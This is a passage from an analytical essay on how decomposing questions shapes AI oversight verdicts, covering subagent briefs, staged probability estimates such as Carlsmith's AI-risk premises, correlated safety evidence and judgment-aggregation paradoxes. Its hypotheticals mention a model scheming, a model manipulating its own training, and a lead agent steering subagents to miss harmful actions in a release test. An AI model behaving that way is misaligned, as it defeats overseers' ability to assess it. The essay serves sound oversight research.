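AI companies now use a version of this arrangement in their products. A lead agent splits up a task and sends the parts to subagents, which usually run on the same model or a smaller one, each in a separate context. The main reason is to keep the lead agent's context small, not to reduce bias. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* (2026) explains that in a long session every file, tangent and half-finished thought stays in the model's context, which makes the session slower and more expensive. A lead agent building a new feature can send a subagent to find out how an existing service handles logins, which keeps the search out of its own context.

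While building its research system, Anthropic found that short instructions from a lead agent to its subagents didn't work well. In a passage quoted in LangChain's *How and when to build multi-agent systems*, the company describes a lead agent that told its subagents to "research the semiconductor shortage". Each subagent read the instruction in a reasonable way, but one looked into the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others both investigated supply chains in 2025.

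More communication between agents wasn't a simple solution either. The software developer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's observation that early versions distracted each other with too many updates. Anthropic settled on giving subagents fuller briefs, with an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear task boundaries. This probably makes subagents more useful, but each part of a fuller brief also gives the lead agent another way to influence the answer.

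| Part of the brief | Problem it prevents | What it may decide in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Subagents guess at the question | Which explanation to look for |
| Output format | The lead agent can't combine the answers | Whether there is room to object |
| Tools and sources | Subagents waste time searching | Which evidence they see |
| Boundaries | Several subagents do the same work | What nobody examines |

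Lecture slides from UT Austin contain a good example of such a brief. It asks a subagent to find out why a PDF of a schedule is out of date and to return the cause, evidence from a particular line of a file, and one minimal fix. The subagent must stop after finding one testable cause, or after 12 minutes. These instructions are much clearer than "Be thorough", and they are sensible for a stale PDF. But the brief assumes that there is only one cause and that the cause is in a file. If there were two causes, a subagent that followed the brief exactly would report only the one it found first.

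According to Blockchain News, Anthropic warns against dividing work by role, with one agent writing features, another writing tests and a third reviewing code, because each handoff loses context. In one experiment, agents divided by role "spent more tokens on coordination than on actual work". The company prefers to keep work together when it depends on the same context.

That is sensible advice for building software, but it can conflict with oversight. An agent that both writes and tests a feature knows exactly what the feature should do, but it may bring the same mistaken assumptions to both jobs. A separate tester might ask a question that never occurred to the first agent, provided the brief doesn't specify what to conclude.

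These accounts describe what made products work better, but none measures how much a lead agent's expectations influence its subagents. In the release assessment, a lead agent that suspected the tests were faulty might write, "Find the fault in the test environment behind these 24 harmful actions. Return the fault, the evidence and one fix." The brief is specific and has a clear output format. A subagent that found a real fault in one of the tests could report it honestly without learning that the model had done the same thing in tests that worked properly.

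## How the rule for combining answers makes the choice of parts decisive

Suppose a developer wants to know how likely its new model is to cause a serious accident in the first year. One decomposer lists six stages that would all have to happen, and the answerers put each at 70%. Another lists six separate routes to an accident, and the answerers give each 10%. Multiplying the stages gives 12%, and combining the routes gives 47%. If the answerers put each of the five later stages at 90% because they assume the earlier ones have happened, multiplying the stages gives 41%.

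```
six necessary stages, 0.7 each:              0.7^6        = 0.12
0.7, then five conditional stages at 0.9:    0.7 × 0.9^5  = 0.41
six independent routes, 0.1 each:            1 − 0.9^6    = 0.47
```

The arithmetic is valid in every line. For stages S1 to Sn that must all happen, the general rule is as follows, where the bar means "given that":

```
P(all stages) = P(S1) × P(S2 | S1) × ... × P(Sn | S1, ..., Sn−1)
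```

Whoever judges the sixth stage therefore has to assume that the other five have already happened. An isolated answerer who reads only "How likely is stage six?" can't do that. Suppose there are even odds that the developer controls the model badly. Each stage has a 95% chance under bad control and a 45% chance under good control, which averages to 70%, so an isolated answerer who says 70% is right. But the chance of all six stages is 37%, because each stage that happens makes bad control more likely, and with it the next stage. Given the first five stages, the sixth has a 94% chance. Multiplying six correct answers of 70% gives an estimate that is 25 percentage points too low, and better answerers wouldn't reduce that error.

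Dependence between routes also affects the combined probability. If six routes each have a 10% chance, the chance that at least one happens is 47% if they are independent, 60% if no two can happen together, and 10% if they always happen together.

The number of stages shouldn't change the estimate. Someone who splits a 70% stage in two should get a pair such as 80% and 87.5%, which multiply back to 70%. An answerer who gives each half 70% lowers the estimate to 49%. For an event with a 50% chance, the stages must average about 71% if there are two, 89% if there are six and 97% if there are twenty. People rarely give figures like 97% for steps in an uncertain future, so a longer chain usually means a lower estimate. Unpacking an event into its cases tends to raise the estimate.

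### Trump's six stages

In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. According to *Multiple stage fallacy*, Silver described six stages that Trump had to survive, from the early free-for-all to the final contest, and gave him at most a 50% chance of surviving each. Multiplying six 50% chances gives about 1.6%.

In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky uses this forecast as the main example of a general mistake, which is to multiply the probabilities of a series of stages without estimating each one as if the earlier stages had succeeded. Even people who know to do this adjust too little, because imagining a surprising success is less persuasive than seeing one. People also overlook other ways of reaching the outcome and avoid extreme probabilities, so a long enough list of stages can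 make anything look unlikely, which will tempt a motivated sceptic to add more.

When Yudkowsky wrote this, Trump had passed four of the six stages, and prediction markets gave him a 74% chance of the nomination. Silver's figures implied 25% at that point. The market price roughly fits a 90% chance of gathering enough delegates and an 80% chance at the convention. Yudkowsky points out how overconfident those numbers would have sounded in advance.

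Trump's victory doesn't by itself show that 2% was wrong, since unlikely things happen. The gap between 25% and 74% is better evidence, because it concerns what Silver should have expected after four successes. Wang (2016) reports in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened* that Silver later thought the starting figure should have been 10–12%. Six stages at about 69% each would have given that figure, so a modest change at each stage changes the forecast sixfold. Wang also agrees with Silver's admission that the forecast had no real statistical model behind it. Silver was slow to abandon his low estimate, which was only 12 or 13% in early January, just before the first votes, according to Fortune (2016).

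Yudkowsky's other example was an estimate by the blogger Jeff Kaufman of the chance that cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them, will work. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) that the estimate did use conditional probabilities, as a footnote explained, and that no alternative route to revival seemed likely enough to matter. He conceded that it is hard to imagine earlier successes vividly enough. An early version of the estimate also had so many entries for "other" problems that together they gave a 75% chance of failure. Listing these problems several times gave them too much weight, whereas people who looked at fault trees gave "all other problems" too little.

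In defence of the method, Kaufman cites conversion funnels, which businesses use to estimate how many people will complete a series of steps, such as visiting a website, choosing a product and paying. Multiplying the rates works well there, probably because the business can measure each rate among people who completed the previous step, so the rates are already conditional. Nobody can measure the equivalent rates for candidates like Trump, such as how often they survive stage five after surviving stage four.

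People can also make the opposite mistake. Van Gelder (2016), in *The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem*, discusses the claim that people fail to multiply along a chain of independent events. If ten independent steps each have a 90% chance of success, the chance that all ten succeed is only 35%, but someone who judges the whole chain by its individual steps may give an estimate closer to 90%.

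### Carlsmith's six premises

A similar argument broke out over a much-discussed estimate of the risk from AI. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022) considers AI systems that make plans, understand how power works, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power. The report splits the question of whether such systems will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, meaning one that destroys most of humanity's future potential, into six premises, each conditional on the ones before it. Multiplying their probabilities gives about 5%.

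The AI researcher Nate Soares replied in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, giving quick estimates of the same premises. Carlsmith later published figures from superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*

| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares | Superforecasters (median) |
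|---|---|---|---|
| Building such AI becomes possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% | 85% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 100% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 40% | 90% | 58% |
| Some systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 95% | 25% |
| This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 95% | 5% |
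| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% | 40% |
| **Six premises multiplied** | **5%** | **69%** | **0.2%** |
| **Another estimate of the same risk** | **5%** (three premises) | **77%** (three premises) | **1%** (direct) |

Soares argues that anyone who tries to look reasonably uncertain about each of n steps will end up with a probability near 1 in 2ⁿ. That is about 1.5% for six premises and 12.5% for three, and Carlsmith's 5% is between the two. Soares's own estimate was eight percentage points lower with six premises than with three, as Soares had predicted.

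Carlsmith had tried to guard against framing by rewriting the argument positively, as a list of ways in which humanity might avoid catastrophe, and got a 95% chance of avoiding it. Soares objects that catastrophe still requires every premise to hold, so uncertainty about each premise still favours survival. A fairer check would also list things that must *all* go right for humanity to survive. Soares's example is at least 20 years to prepare (50%), a fairly easy technical problem (75%) and a competent research culture (60%), which multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival.

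In replies published with Soares's comments, Carlsmith says that some claims do require many things to happen, such as the claim that you will win the lottery and shortly afterwards get hit by lightning while a shark eats you. A good decomposition should capture how many separate conditions a claim has without inventing more. If one underlying factor links several stages, such as Trump being a very effective campaigner, the decomposer should make it a separate premise. Carlsmith also doubts that survival needs all three of Soares's conditions, since people might, for instance, solve an easy problem in less than 20 years.

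Carlsmith seems right about this, but the decomposer still has to decide which conditions are separate before anyone estimates a probability, and people who disagree about the answer will probably disagree about that too. The three-premise version is only a weak check on the 5%, because Carlsmith wrote it after getting used to the six premises, as he acknowledges in the report. He has since raised the estimate to more than 10%.

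The choice of stages still can't explain most of the disagreement. Soares's two estimates differ by eight points, while Soares and Carlsmith are 64 points apart on the same six premises. Soares also takes the size of the gap to mean that he and Carlsmith disagree about AI itself.

The superforecasters' direct estimate was five times the product of their estimates for the premises. This seems to support Yudkowsky's view strongly, but part of the gap may come from how the forecasts were combined. The 0.2% is the product of the median forecasts for each premise, which can differ from the median of the forecasters' own products. Suppose one forecaster gives two premises 100% and 20%, a second gives them 20% and 100%, and a third gives them 20% and 20%. The median for each premise is 20%, so the product of the medians is 4%. The forecasters' own products are 20%, 20% and 4%, so their median is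 20%, which is five times as high even though no forecaster made a mistake.

### Whether splitting improves forecasts

In early research on decomposition, people mostly estimated quantities. To estimate how many nappies a country uses in a year, for example, you can multiply the number of babies by the number each one uses. In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) collected 1,078 estimates from 280 people on ten problems. Splitting a problem improved accuracy when the answer was an extreme and uncertain number, but otherwise it often made estimates worse.

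Multiplying guesses can work well because errors may cancel. If you guess twice as many babies as there are and half as many nappies per baby as each uses, you get the right total. Errors in a chain of probabilities are less likely to cancel. If each of six stages really has a 95% chance and cautious answerers say 85%, all six errors lower the estimate, which drops from 74% to 38%. So MacGregor and Armstrong's success with large quantities is little evidence of how well staged forecasts work.

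The 2006 review of judgmental forecasting by Lawrence and colleagues found surprisingly little research on whether decomposition works, and few studies had compared it with a control group making holistic forecasts. The review, which *The Evidence for Question Decomposition is Weak* quotes at length, describes a 1990 experiment by Edmundson in which people extended a series of numbers more accurately when they estimated the trend, the seasonal pattern and the random part separately. In a 2005 study, people did better when they estimated the effects of several special events one by one. But the review also cites a warning from Goodwin and Wright that decomposition can reduce accuracy if the parts are less familiar than the whole or if answering so many questions tires people out.

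*The Evidence for Question Decomposition is Weak* notes that extending a sales trend is very different from multiplying the probabilities of six political events. It suggests that four forecasters could test the second method in under six hours, spending 20 minutes on each of about 70 forecasts, some split and some not. A commenter adds that people who split a question usually think about it for longer, so an improvement might come from the extra effort. Some informal evidence supports splitting questions. A comment under Yudkowsky's post quotes a Facebook discussion in which someone who had made predictions for the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament team, recalled that the top forecasters used staged estimates all the time.

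*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test, using language models. The researchers took 500 questions about events in late 2025 and had an AI agent write three to five subquestions for each. GPT-5 researched and forecast the subquestions. Gemini 3 Pro then read everything and gave a final probability, so the subquestion forecasts were not multiplied together. The researchers measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and what happened. Lower is better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25.

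| | Without subquestions | With subquestions |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.141 | 0.132 |
| Calibration error (lower is better) | 0.026 | 0.008 |
| Ability to tell yes from no (higher is better) | 0.091 | 0.083 |

The improvement came entirely from calibration, meaning how well the stated probabilities matched the actual frequencies. The forecasts became slightly worse at separating events that happened from events that didn't. One possible explanation is that forecasts from the models in this study tended to be too high. They averaged between 37% and 42%, but only 29% of the events happened, so anything that lowered them might have improved calibration.

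The subquestions helped in 94.4% of Bosse and colleagues' resamples of the data, so the benefit is likely but not certain. The researchers also gathered the extra material two days later than the rest, and the comparison forecasts drew on less research. In a fairer control, they would have put the same effort into the main question.

Models' errors in a chain can also go the opposite way from those Yudkowsky describes. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) examines agents that answer a chain of questions and report their confidence at each step. If ct is the reported confidence at step t, pt the true success rate at that step and R the true rate at which every step succeeds, then:

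```
product of ct − R = (product of ct − product of pt) − (R − product of pt)
```

The first bracket is the effect of misjudged confidence, and the second is the effect of dependence between steps. In the only condition where errors at different steps were positively correlated, the multiplied confidences averaged about 0.47 when they should have averaged about 0.05. A chain can look too unlikely when cautious people estimate its steps, or too reliable when overconfident models do.

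Direct judgment also has problems. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) tested a model called Jev on a version of a classic puzzle, which asks whether it is more probable that someone has a particular job, or that they have that job and also belong to an activist group. The first must be at least as probable as the second. Jev answered correctly in all 500 trials with the original wording and wrongly in all 500 with an edited version. It may have learned the famous puzzle rather than the rule behind it.

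Models may also choose the wrong subquestions. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) had models forecast the same event several times. They call a subquestion a crux if the forecasts disagree on it and a different answer could have changed the conclusion. Before a college basketball game between Iowa State and Kentucky, the model expected the result to depend on free throws, but one actual crux was whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game.

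Models named cruxes in advance for 59 basketball games and 15 events from the forecasting site Metaculus, and these overlapped with the actual cruxes less than a random shuffle would. For the basketball games, the model had read every scouting report the forecasts would use, so missing information can't explain the mismatch. Some of it may come from how broad the predicted cruxes were, although Reber and colleagues tried three definitions of a match. A decomposer that lists subquestions before anyone has reasoned about the main question may therefore leave out the ones its conclusion depends on.

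### Ten papers, one assumption

Reber and colleagues' method can't find an assumption that every forecast shares, because no forecast contradicts it. A shared assumption also makes the ten papers in Bowkis and colleagues' example misleading. An AI agent writes all ten as evidence that the next model isn't scheming (pursuing a hidden goal), and all ten rely on the same theory of how models come to behave as they do.

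A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose each paper is twice as likely to reach a reassuring result if the model is safe, provided that the theory is true. If the theory is false, a reassuring result is equally likely either way and tells you nothing. Let a be the probability that the theory is true, and assume the papers are otherwise independent. The combined likelihood ratio of ten reassuring papers is then:

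```
treated as independent:     2^10 = 1,024
with a shared assumption:   1 / (a/1,024 + (1 − a))
with a = 0.9:               9.9
```

A reader who starts from even odds and treats the papers as independent concludes that the model has a 0.1% chance of being unsafe. If the reader accounts for the shared assumption, the chance is 9.2%. More papers would hardly help, because the ratio can never exceed 1/(1 − a), which is 10 here, but checking the theory would help much more.

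The list of subquestions can completely hide the fact that all ten answers depend on the theory. If the decomposer asks one subquestion per paper, such as "How strongly does this experiment support safety?", every answerer may answer carefully and accurately without anyone asking whether the theory is true. Asking directly about the theory would reveal the dependence.

Some sources of correlation are easy to see, such as two papers using the same technique, but others are not. According to Bowkis and colleagues, AI agents share weights and training data, human reviewers share biases, and papers share methods and concepts. Three results can be dependent even when every pair of them is independent. For example, if you toss two coins, knowing how one landed doesn't tell you how the other landed or whether they match, but any two of these facts determine the third.

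Correlations can also change suddenly. If the new model has learned to manipulate its own training, every paper that assumed it couldn't do so becomes unreliable at once.

Bowkis and colleagues conclude that existing oversight methods have no satisfactory way of combining such results. In debate, where two AI systems argue before a judge, the usual approach is to split a claim into steps of a deductive argument, so that the conclusion follows if every step is true. But the parts of a safety assessment are probabilities with complicated links between them. Asking an agent to pick out a few key papers would simplify the links, but the result would depend on which papers it chose. The researchers think techniques from forecasting and safety engineering might help, including diagrams that show which pieces of evidence depend on which.

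If stages tend to happen together, multiplying their separate probabilities therefore makes the outcome look too unlikely. Neglecting dependence has the opposite effect with evidence, because multiplying the separate strengths of pieces that tend to be wrong together makes the conclusion look too certain.

### Passing every part and failing the whole

An overseer can avoid multiplying by asking only whether each part passes, but lawyers have long worried about the results of doing this. Schwartz and Sober's *The Conjunction Problem and the Logic of Jury Findings* gives the example of a negligence suit, in which the plaintiff has to prove that the other side breached a duty, that the breach caused harm, and that there were damages. If each element has a probability of 0.6 and they are independent, the probability of all three is 0.216. Jurors who check each element against a standard of "more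 likely than not" will find for the plaintiff, while jurors who apply that standard to the whole claim won't. Each element would need a probability of about 0.79 for the whole claim to reach 0.5. Ought's weakest-link rule, which accepted a claim if every step scored above a threshold, has the same problem.

Voting can produce a similar conflict without any probabilities. Suppose three reviewers agree that the developer should release its model only if both the safeguards work and the tests are a good guide to ordinary use.

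| | Do the safeguards work? | Are the tests a good guide? | Release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reviewer 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Reviewer 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

The developer releases the model if it counts votes on the two premises, but not if it counts votes on the conclusion. This problem became known as the doctrinal paradox. The legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager analysed it in courts with several judges, in work that includes *The One and the Many* (1993).

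In *Arizona v. Fulminante* (1991), the US Supreme Court had to decide whether a man convicted of murder should get a new trial because of how the authorities had obtained his confession. Five of the nine justices thought the confession was coerced. A different five thought a coerced confession did not require a new trial if it had made no difference to the verdict, and a third group of five thought this one could have made a difference. Together, those majorities required a new trial, but only four justices supported one based on their own views of all the issues. Justice Kennedy, who did not think the confession was coerced, accepted the majority's finding that it was and provided the fifth vote.

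Factored cognition can make the conflict impossible to see. If different people answer each subquestion, nobody forms an opinion on the whole question, and the overseer sees only two votes of 2 to 1. The votes would be the same if two reviewers had said yes to both questions and one had said no to both, in which case a majority would support release.

Neither way of counting is always better. Suppose each reviewer judges each premise correctly 80% of the time, independently of everything else. The chance that the group approves the release is then:

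| Which premises are true | Voting on each premise | Voting on the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 80% | 70% |
| Only one | 9% | 7% |
| Neither | 1% | 0.5% |

Voting on the premises approves more safe models and more unsafe ones, so an overseer who fears a bad release much more than a needless delay might prefer a vote on the conclusion. If the reviewers are copies of one AI model, their mistakes won't be independent, and adding reviewers will help less than it does in these figures.

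### List and Pettit's theorem

It would be natural to look for a better voting rule. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that no rule can meet a short list of reasonable conditions when a group votes on two separate premises, on whether both are true, and on the negations of all three. The conditions are:

- **Universal domain:** the rule works for any combination of opinions, as long as each person's opinions are complete and consistent.
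- **Anonymity:** it doesn't matter who holds which opinion.
- **Systematicity:** the group's answer to a question depends only on people's answers to that question, and in the same way for every question.
- **Collective rationality:** the group answers every question, doesn't contradict itself and accepts whatever follows from its answers.

Two of the three reviewers accept "the safeguards work", two accept "the tests are a good guide", and two accept "these are not both true". Anonymity means that only the number of supporters counts, and systematicity means that the same number must have the same effect on every question. The group must therefore accept all three statements or reject all three. Accepting them all is a contradiction, and so is rejecting them all, because the group would then have to say that the safeguards don't work, that the tests aren't a good guide, and that the first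 two statements are both true.

Any usable rule must violate at least one condition. A group that votes on the premises and derives the conclusion from them violates systematicity, because it ignores direct votes on the conclusion. This keeps the group's answers consistent, but makes the result depend on which statements the decomposer chose as premises.

### Choosing the premises

The same three reviewers can reach the opposite verdict, without changing their minds about anything, if the decomposer chooses a different pair of premises. "Both requirements hold" is logically the same as "at least one holds, and they both hold or both fail". All three reviewers accept that at least one holds. Only Reviewer 1 thinks that they both hold or both fail, so the reviewers reject that premise by 2 to 1 and the developer doesn't release the model. This pair of premises is artificial, and a reviewer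 would probably ask why the decomposer had chosen it, but more natural pairs can have the same effect.

Adding a premise can produce an even stranger result. Suppose release also requires that the model lacks dangerous skills. One reviewer thinks the safeguards fail, another distrusts the tests, and the third thinks the model has dangerous skills, but each accepts the other two premises. Every premise then passes by 2 to 1, so the rule leads to a release that every reviewer opposes. This could easily happen with specialists, each of whom spots a serious problem in their own area and is outvoted by the others.

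Franz Dietrich has studied how much someone can influence a group's decision by setting the agenda, meaning the list of statements the group votes on. *Judgment Aggregation: (Im)possibility Theorems* (2006) shows that different independence conditions protect against different kinds of manipulation by agenda setters and voters, but that such conditions conflict with quite minimal requirements on a voting rule. Dietrich proposes requiring independence only for the premises. This works if the premises are logically independent, so that any combination of answers to them is possible, but it doesn't determine which independent premises to use.

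*Judgment Aggregation and Agenda Manipulation* (Dietrich, 2016) examines when adding or removing statements leaves the group's other judgments unchanged. The two central requirements are that the group settles each statement using only people's opinions on that statement, and that it respects any consensus, even one that people's answers imply without stating it. The three reviewers who all opposed release had such a consensus, and voting on the premises overrode it. Dietrich proves that for almost all agendas, the only rules that meet both requirements are dictatorships, in which one person's opinions always decide.

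A developer could follow such a rule by letting one reviewer answer every subquestion. That reviewer's verdict would be the same for any logically equivalent list of subquestions, but it would depend on one person's judgment, including any mistakes the other two reviewers might have caught.

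## Ways to detect and reduce the decomposer's influence

Splitting a question always involves choices, but an overseer can find out how much those choices affected the answer and reduce their influence. Researchers have tested few of the obvious remedies on decomposition itself, so much of the evidence comes from related tasks.

### Shuffling the subquestions

Randomising the order helps when one person or one conversation handles several subquestions. The overseer repeats the assessment many times in random orders and compares runs that began with different subquestions. In the 1980 reporters survey, 57% of people said yes to both questions in one order and 74% in the other. An overseer needs about 120 runs in each order to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that large, which is much easier to do with a language model than with human interviews.

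Shuffling can't show which order gives the better answer. The average of the two survey figures is about 65%, and there is no particular reason to trust that number either. With only one run, a random order leaves the direction of the bias to chance.

The overseer also needs to know how much the answers vary for other reasons. *Judged in Company* (2026) tested models by randomly changing which items they judged together in one prompt. When the models judged harm or graded answers, regrouping changed 11–22% of each main model's decisions. Rewording the instruction or renaming the answer keys changed at most 8.4%, and numerical noise at most 2.1%. For star ratings, regrouping changed less than 4%. The researchers therefore claim a general effect only for judgments with real ambiguity. An overseer who tried shuffling on clear-cut subquestions could wrongly conclude that context doesn't matter.

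Some subquestions have to stay in order. In amplification, later subquestions depend on the answers to earlier ones, and in a chain of conditional probabilities, each stage's probability is conditional on the stages before it.

### A holistic judgment for comparison

Asking someone to answer the main question directly, before they see the subquestions, can expose a missing part or a bad recombination rule. The superforecasters' direct estimate of AI risk, for example, was five times the product of their estimates for the six premises. A gap like that is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show which answer is wrong. If the two answers agree, the person answering directly may share the decomposer's assumptions.

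It is hard to compare judgments made with and without decomposition fairly. *AI Rater Discrimination Depends on Scoring Protocol in Complex Clinical Decision-Making* (2026) had AI raters assess software that advises doctors on type 2 diabetes. Under one protocol, the raters went through a list of criteria for each patient, judging one criterion at a time. Under the other, they gave a single score from 0 to 100 without seeing the criteria. The researchers acknowledge that their result combines the effect of the criteria with the effect of the scoring format.

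When the holistic judge's verdict differs from the recombination rule's output, a third answer would help locate the cause. The judge could then read the subanswers, without knowing the rule's output, and give a second verdict. If the second verdict differs from the first, something in the subanswers changed the judge's assessment, and if it differs from the rule's output, the rule is worth examining.

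### Letting answerers object

Loaded wording does the most harm when the answerer has no way to challenge it. The answer form could let the answerer answer the subquestion, refuse and name the doubtful assumption, or reword the subquestion and answer the new version. For example, an answerer who is given "How much did noticing the test reduce harmful actions?" could change it to "How did the rates differ between the two groups?" The overseer should keep both versions, because otherwise the person recombining the subanswers may read the new answer as a reply to the old question.

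No one seems to have directly tested letting answerers reject subquestions that rest on false assumptions. It depends on answerers noticing the problem, and language models often accept plausible false assumptions. But even an unreliable answerer could be useful. Suppose 20 of 200 subquestions rest on a false assumption, and the answerer rejects 12 of those 20 and 9 of the 180 sound ones. A little over half of the 21 rejections are then justified, so they are worth reading. Removing the rejected subquestions reduces the share of bad ones from 10% to 4.5%.

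An answerer who rewrites a subquestion instead of refusing it may replace a hard question with an easier one, or with one that suits their own view. The answerer would then also be shaping how the problem is framed, and nobody would be checking their changes.

### Showing answerers the main question

Showing answerers the main question restores some of the context that isolation removes, but also makes it easier for them to lean towards the verdict the decomposition favors. The two experiments on isolation found signs of both effects, but neither varied only whether answerers saw the main question.

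The overseer could ask for one answer before revealing the main question and another after, with a reason for any change. "The customer had asked for the deletion" is a good reason to change a verdict of "harmful", but "the model seems safe overall" is not. The main question also needs neutral wording.

### Looking for missing parts

The person who wrote the list is poorly placed to notice what is missing from it. *Reasons for Confidence* describes how a tentative preference for one answer could gradually bias a person's memory search towards evidence for it. It is better for someone else to look for omissions, as METR did when it reviewed Anthropic's sabotage assessment and asked for an extra claim. That person should probably write their own list before reading the decomposer's, because people who saw a fault tree with branches removed tended to overlook what was missing.

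Two independent lists also allow a rough estimate of how much is still missing. Biologists use the same method to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. If one list has n1 items, the other has n2, and m items appear on both, then:

```
estimated total = n1 × n2 / m
```

Suppose two reviewers list eight and six dangers, with four in common. The estimated total is 8 × 6 / 4 = 12, and they have found ten different ones, so about two are missing. The method assumes that finding a danger on one list doesn't make it more likely to be on the other. Two copies of one model might produce the same eight dangers, and the estimated total would then be eight, with none missing.

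A reviewer searching for missing parts can also add too many. Each added danger gives an answerer another chance to overestimate a small probability, and may take weight away from more important items.

### Several independent decomposers

Using several decomposers reduces the influence of any one person's choices. Each splits the question without seeing the others' subquestions, the answerers work through every split, and the overseer averages the final answers.

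How much this helps depends on what the decomposers have in common. Suppose all of them tend to err in the same direction by an amount b. Their individual errors vary around b with a standard deviation of σ, and the correlation between any two decomposers' errors is ρ. The mean squared error of an average of K decompositions is then:

```
mean squared error = b² + σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/K)
```

Suppose b = 0.1, σ = 0.2 and ρ = 0.25, where 0.1 might mean ten percentage points on the probability of an accident. The root mean squared error, which gives the typical size of the error, is 0.22 for one decomposer and 0.16 for five. It never falls below 0.14, however many decomposers the overseer adds. Four decomposers with uncorrelated errors would do as well as an unlimited number whose errors have a correlation of 0.25, so finding different kinds of decomposer can reduce the error more than finding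 many.

The overseer can't see b or ρ, only how much the answers differ. The expected variance between them is σ²(1 − ρ), which doesn't include b at all. With five decomposers and the same b and σ:

| Correlation between errors | Typical spread of the answers | Typical error of their average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| 0.9 | 0.06 | 0.22 |

Agreement between decompositions can't rule out a shared bias. In this example, the decomposers' average gets worse as they agree more closely. Five samples from one language model could easily resemble the last row, and an overseer might take their agreement as confirmation.

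*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) is the nearest recent study, but it is about repeated estimates rather than repeated decompositions.

### Can people ignore the number of branches?

Partition dependence, the tendency towards equal shares for every branch on a list, has been the subject of more debiasing tests than most of the other problems. The results suggest that a warning is not enough.

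Xing, Williams and colleagues (2020), in *Partition dependence in financial aid distribution to income categories*, asked people at Wesleyan University to divide a $42.6 million aid budget among six income brackets. For some participants, five of the brackets covered family incomes up to $75,000, and for others only one did. Participants were told they could give any bracket 0% or 100%. In the first experiment, with 121 people, families below $75,000 received 94.7% of the money when five brackets covered them and 49.4% when only one did.

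A pull towards equal shares can't be the whole explanation. To fit the results, the formula would need a λ of 0.68 and a real preference for giving these families 119% of the budget, which is impossible. People also gave the most money to the lowest bracket in both sets, although it ended at $15,000 in one and $75,000 in the other.

In their second experiment, Xing and colleagues showed every participant both sets of brackets, then had them use the last digit of their student ID number to pick which set to fill in, so they could see the choice was arbitrary. Participants still showed clear partition dependence. Showing an answerer a second decomposition may therefore do little to reduce the bias if they must answer within the first. But the bias doesn't appear everywhere. Xing and colleagues cite three failed attempts to replicate an experiment in which people chose sweets from differently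 arranged bowls.

Other tests changed the answer format or trained the participants:

- *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* let people give a range instead of a single probability. Their ranges still depended on the partition, but some people widened them to cover both the suggested partition and the correct one, which at least made their uncertainty visible.
- *How common depictions of wealth distributions can bias people to underestimate inequality* trained participants in the concepts they needed and excluded those who failed a quiz, about a quarter of the people who were otherwise eligible. The researchers still conclude that the way a chart divides the population can bias people.

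Correcting people's answers afterwards may work better than asking them to correct themselves. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* proposes such a method and reports preliminary evidence that it reduces the bias. A simplified version can be derived from the equal-shares formula. The developer asks an expert three separate yes/no questions about the model's rate of harmful action in ordinary use. Each question has two branches, so each answer contains the same unwanted λ/2.

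| Is the rate... | Real belief | Answer if λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| below 3%? | 40% | 43% |
| between 3% and 5%? | 20% | 29% |
| below 5%? | 60% | 57% |

The first two answers should add up to the third, but their sum exceeds it by 15 points. That excess is λ/2, so λ is 0.3. Subtracting 0.15 from each answer and dividing by 0.7 recovers the expert's real beliefs. This only works if λ is the same for all three questions, and the replications of the weather and share-price experiments suggest that it can vary a lot. Real answers are also noisy, so one set of three questions would give a poor estimate of λ.

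### The mediating assessments protocol

Daniel Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony designed the mediating assessments protocol for decisions such as whether to buy a company. It combines decomposition with a delayed holistic judgment. MIT Sloan Management Review's *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* describes the steps:

1. Before looking at the case in detail, the decision-makers choose a handful of key assessments, such as the quality of the target's management.
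2. Different people assess each one separately, using only the evidence relevant to it, and finish with a numerical rating.
3. The board discusses the ratings one at a time. Nobody comments on the deal as a whole until all the ratings are complete, unless someone discovers a deal-breaker such as accounting fraud.
4. The board looks at all the ratings together, discusses the whole decision and votes.

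Choosing the assessments early makes it harder to drop an awkward subquestion later. Without such a list, a serious problem can end up in an appendix as enthusiasm for a deal grows. Separate ratings also limit the halo effect, in which, for example, a good product demonstration makes the management team look better. The assessors do know the main question, and the protocol asks them how strongly their evidence favours the deal, "leaving aside how important this topic is to the overall decision".

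The evidence for scoring parts separately before making an overall judgment comes mostly from job interviews. In 1956, while serving in the Israeli Army, Kahneman replaced interviewers' overall ratings of recruits with separate scores for six traits, including punctuality and sociability. A simple average of the six scores predicted performance better than an intuitive judgment from an unstructured interview. An intuitive judgment made *after* the six scores was also useful, and combining it with the average gave the best predictions.

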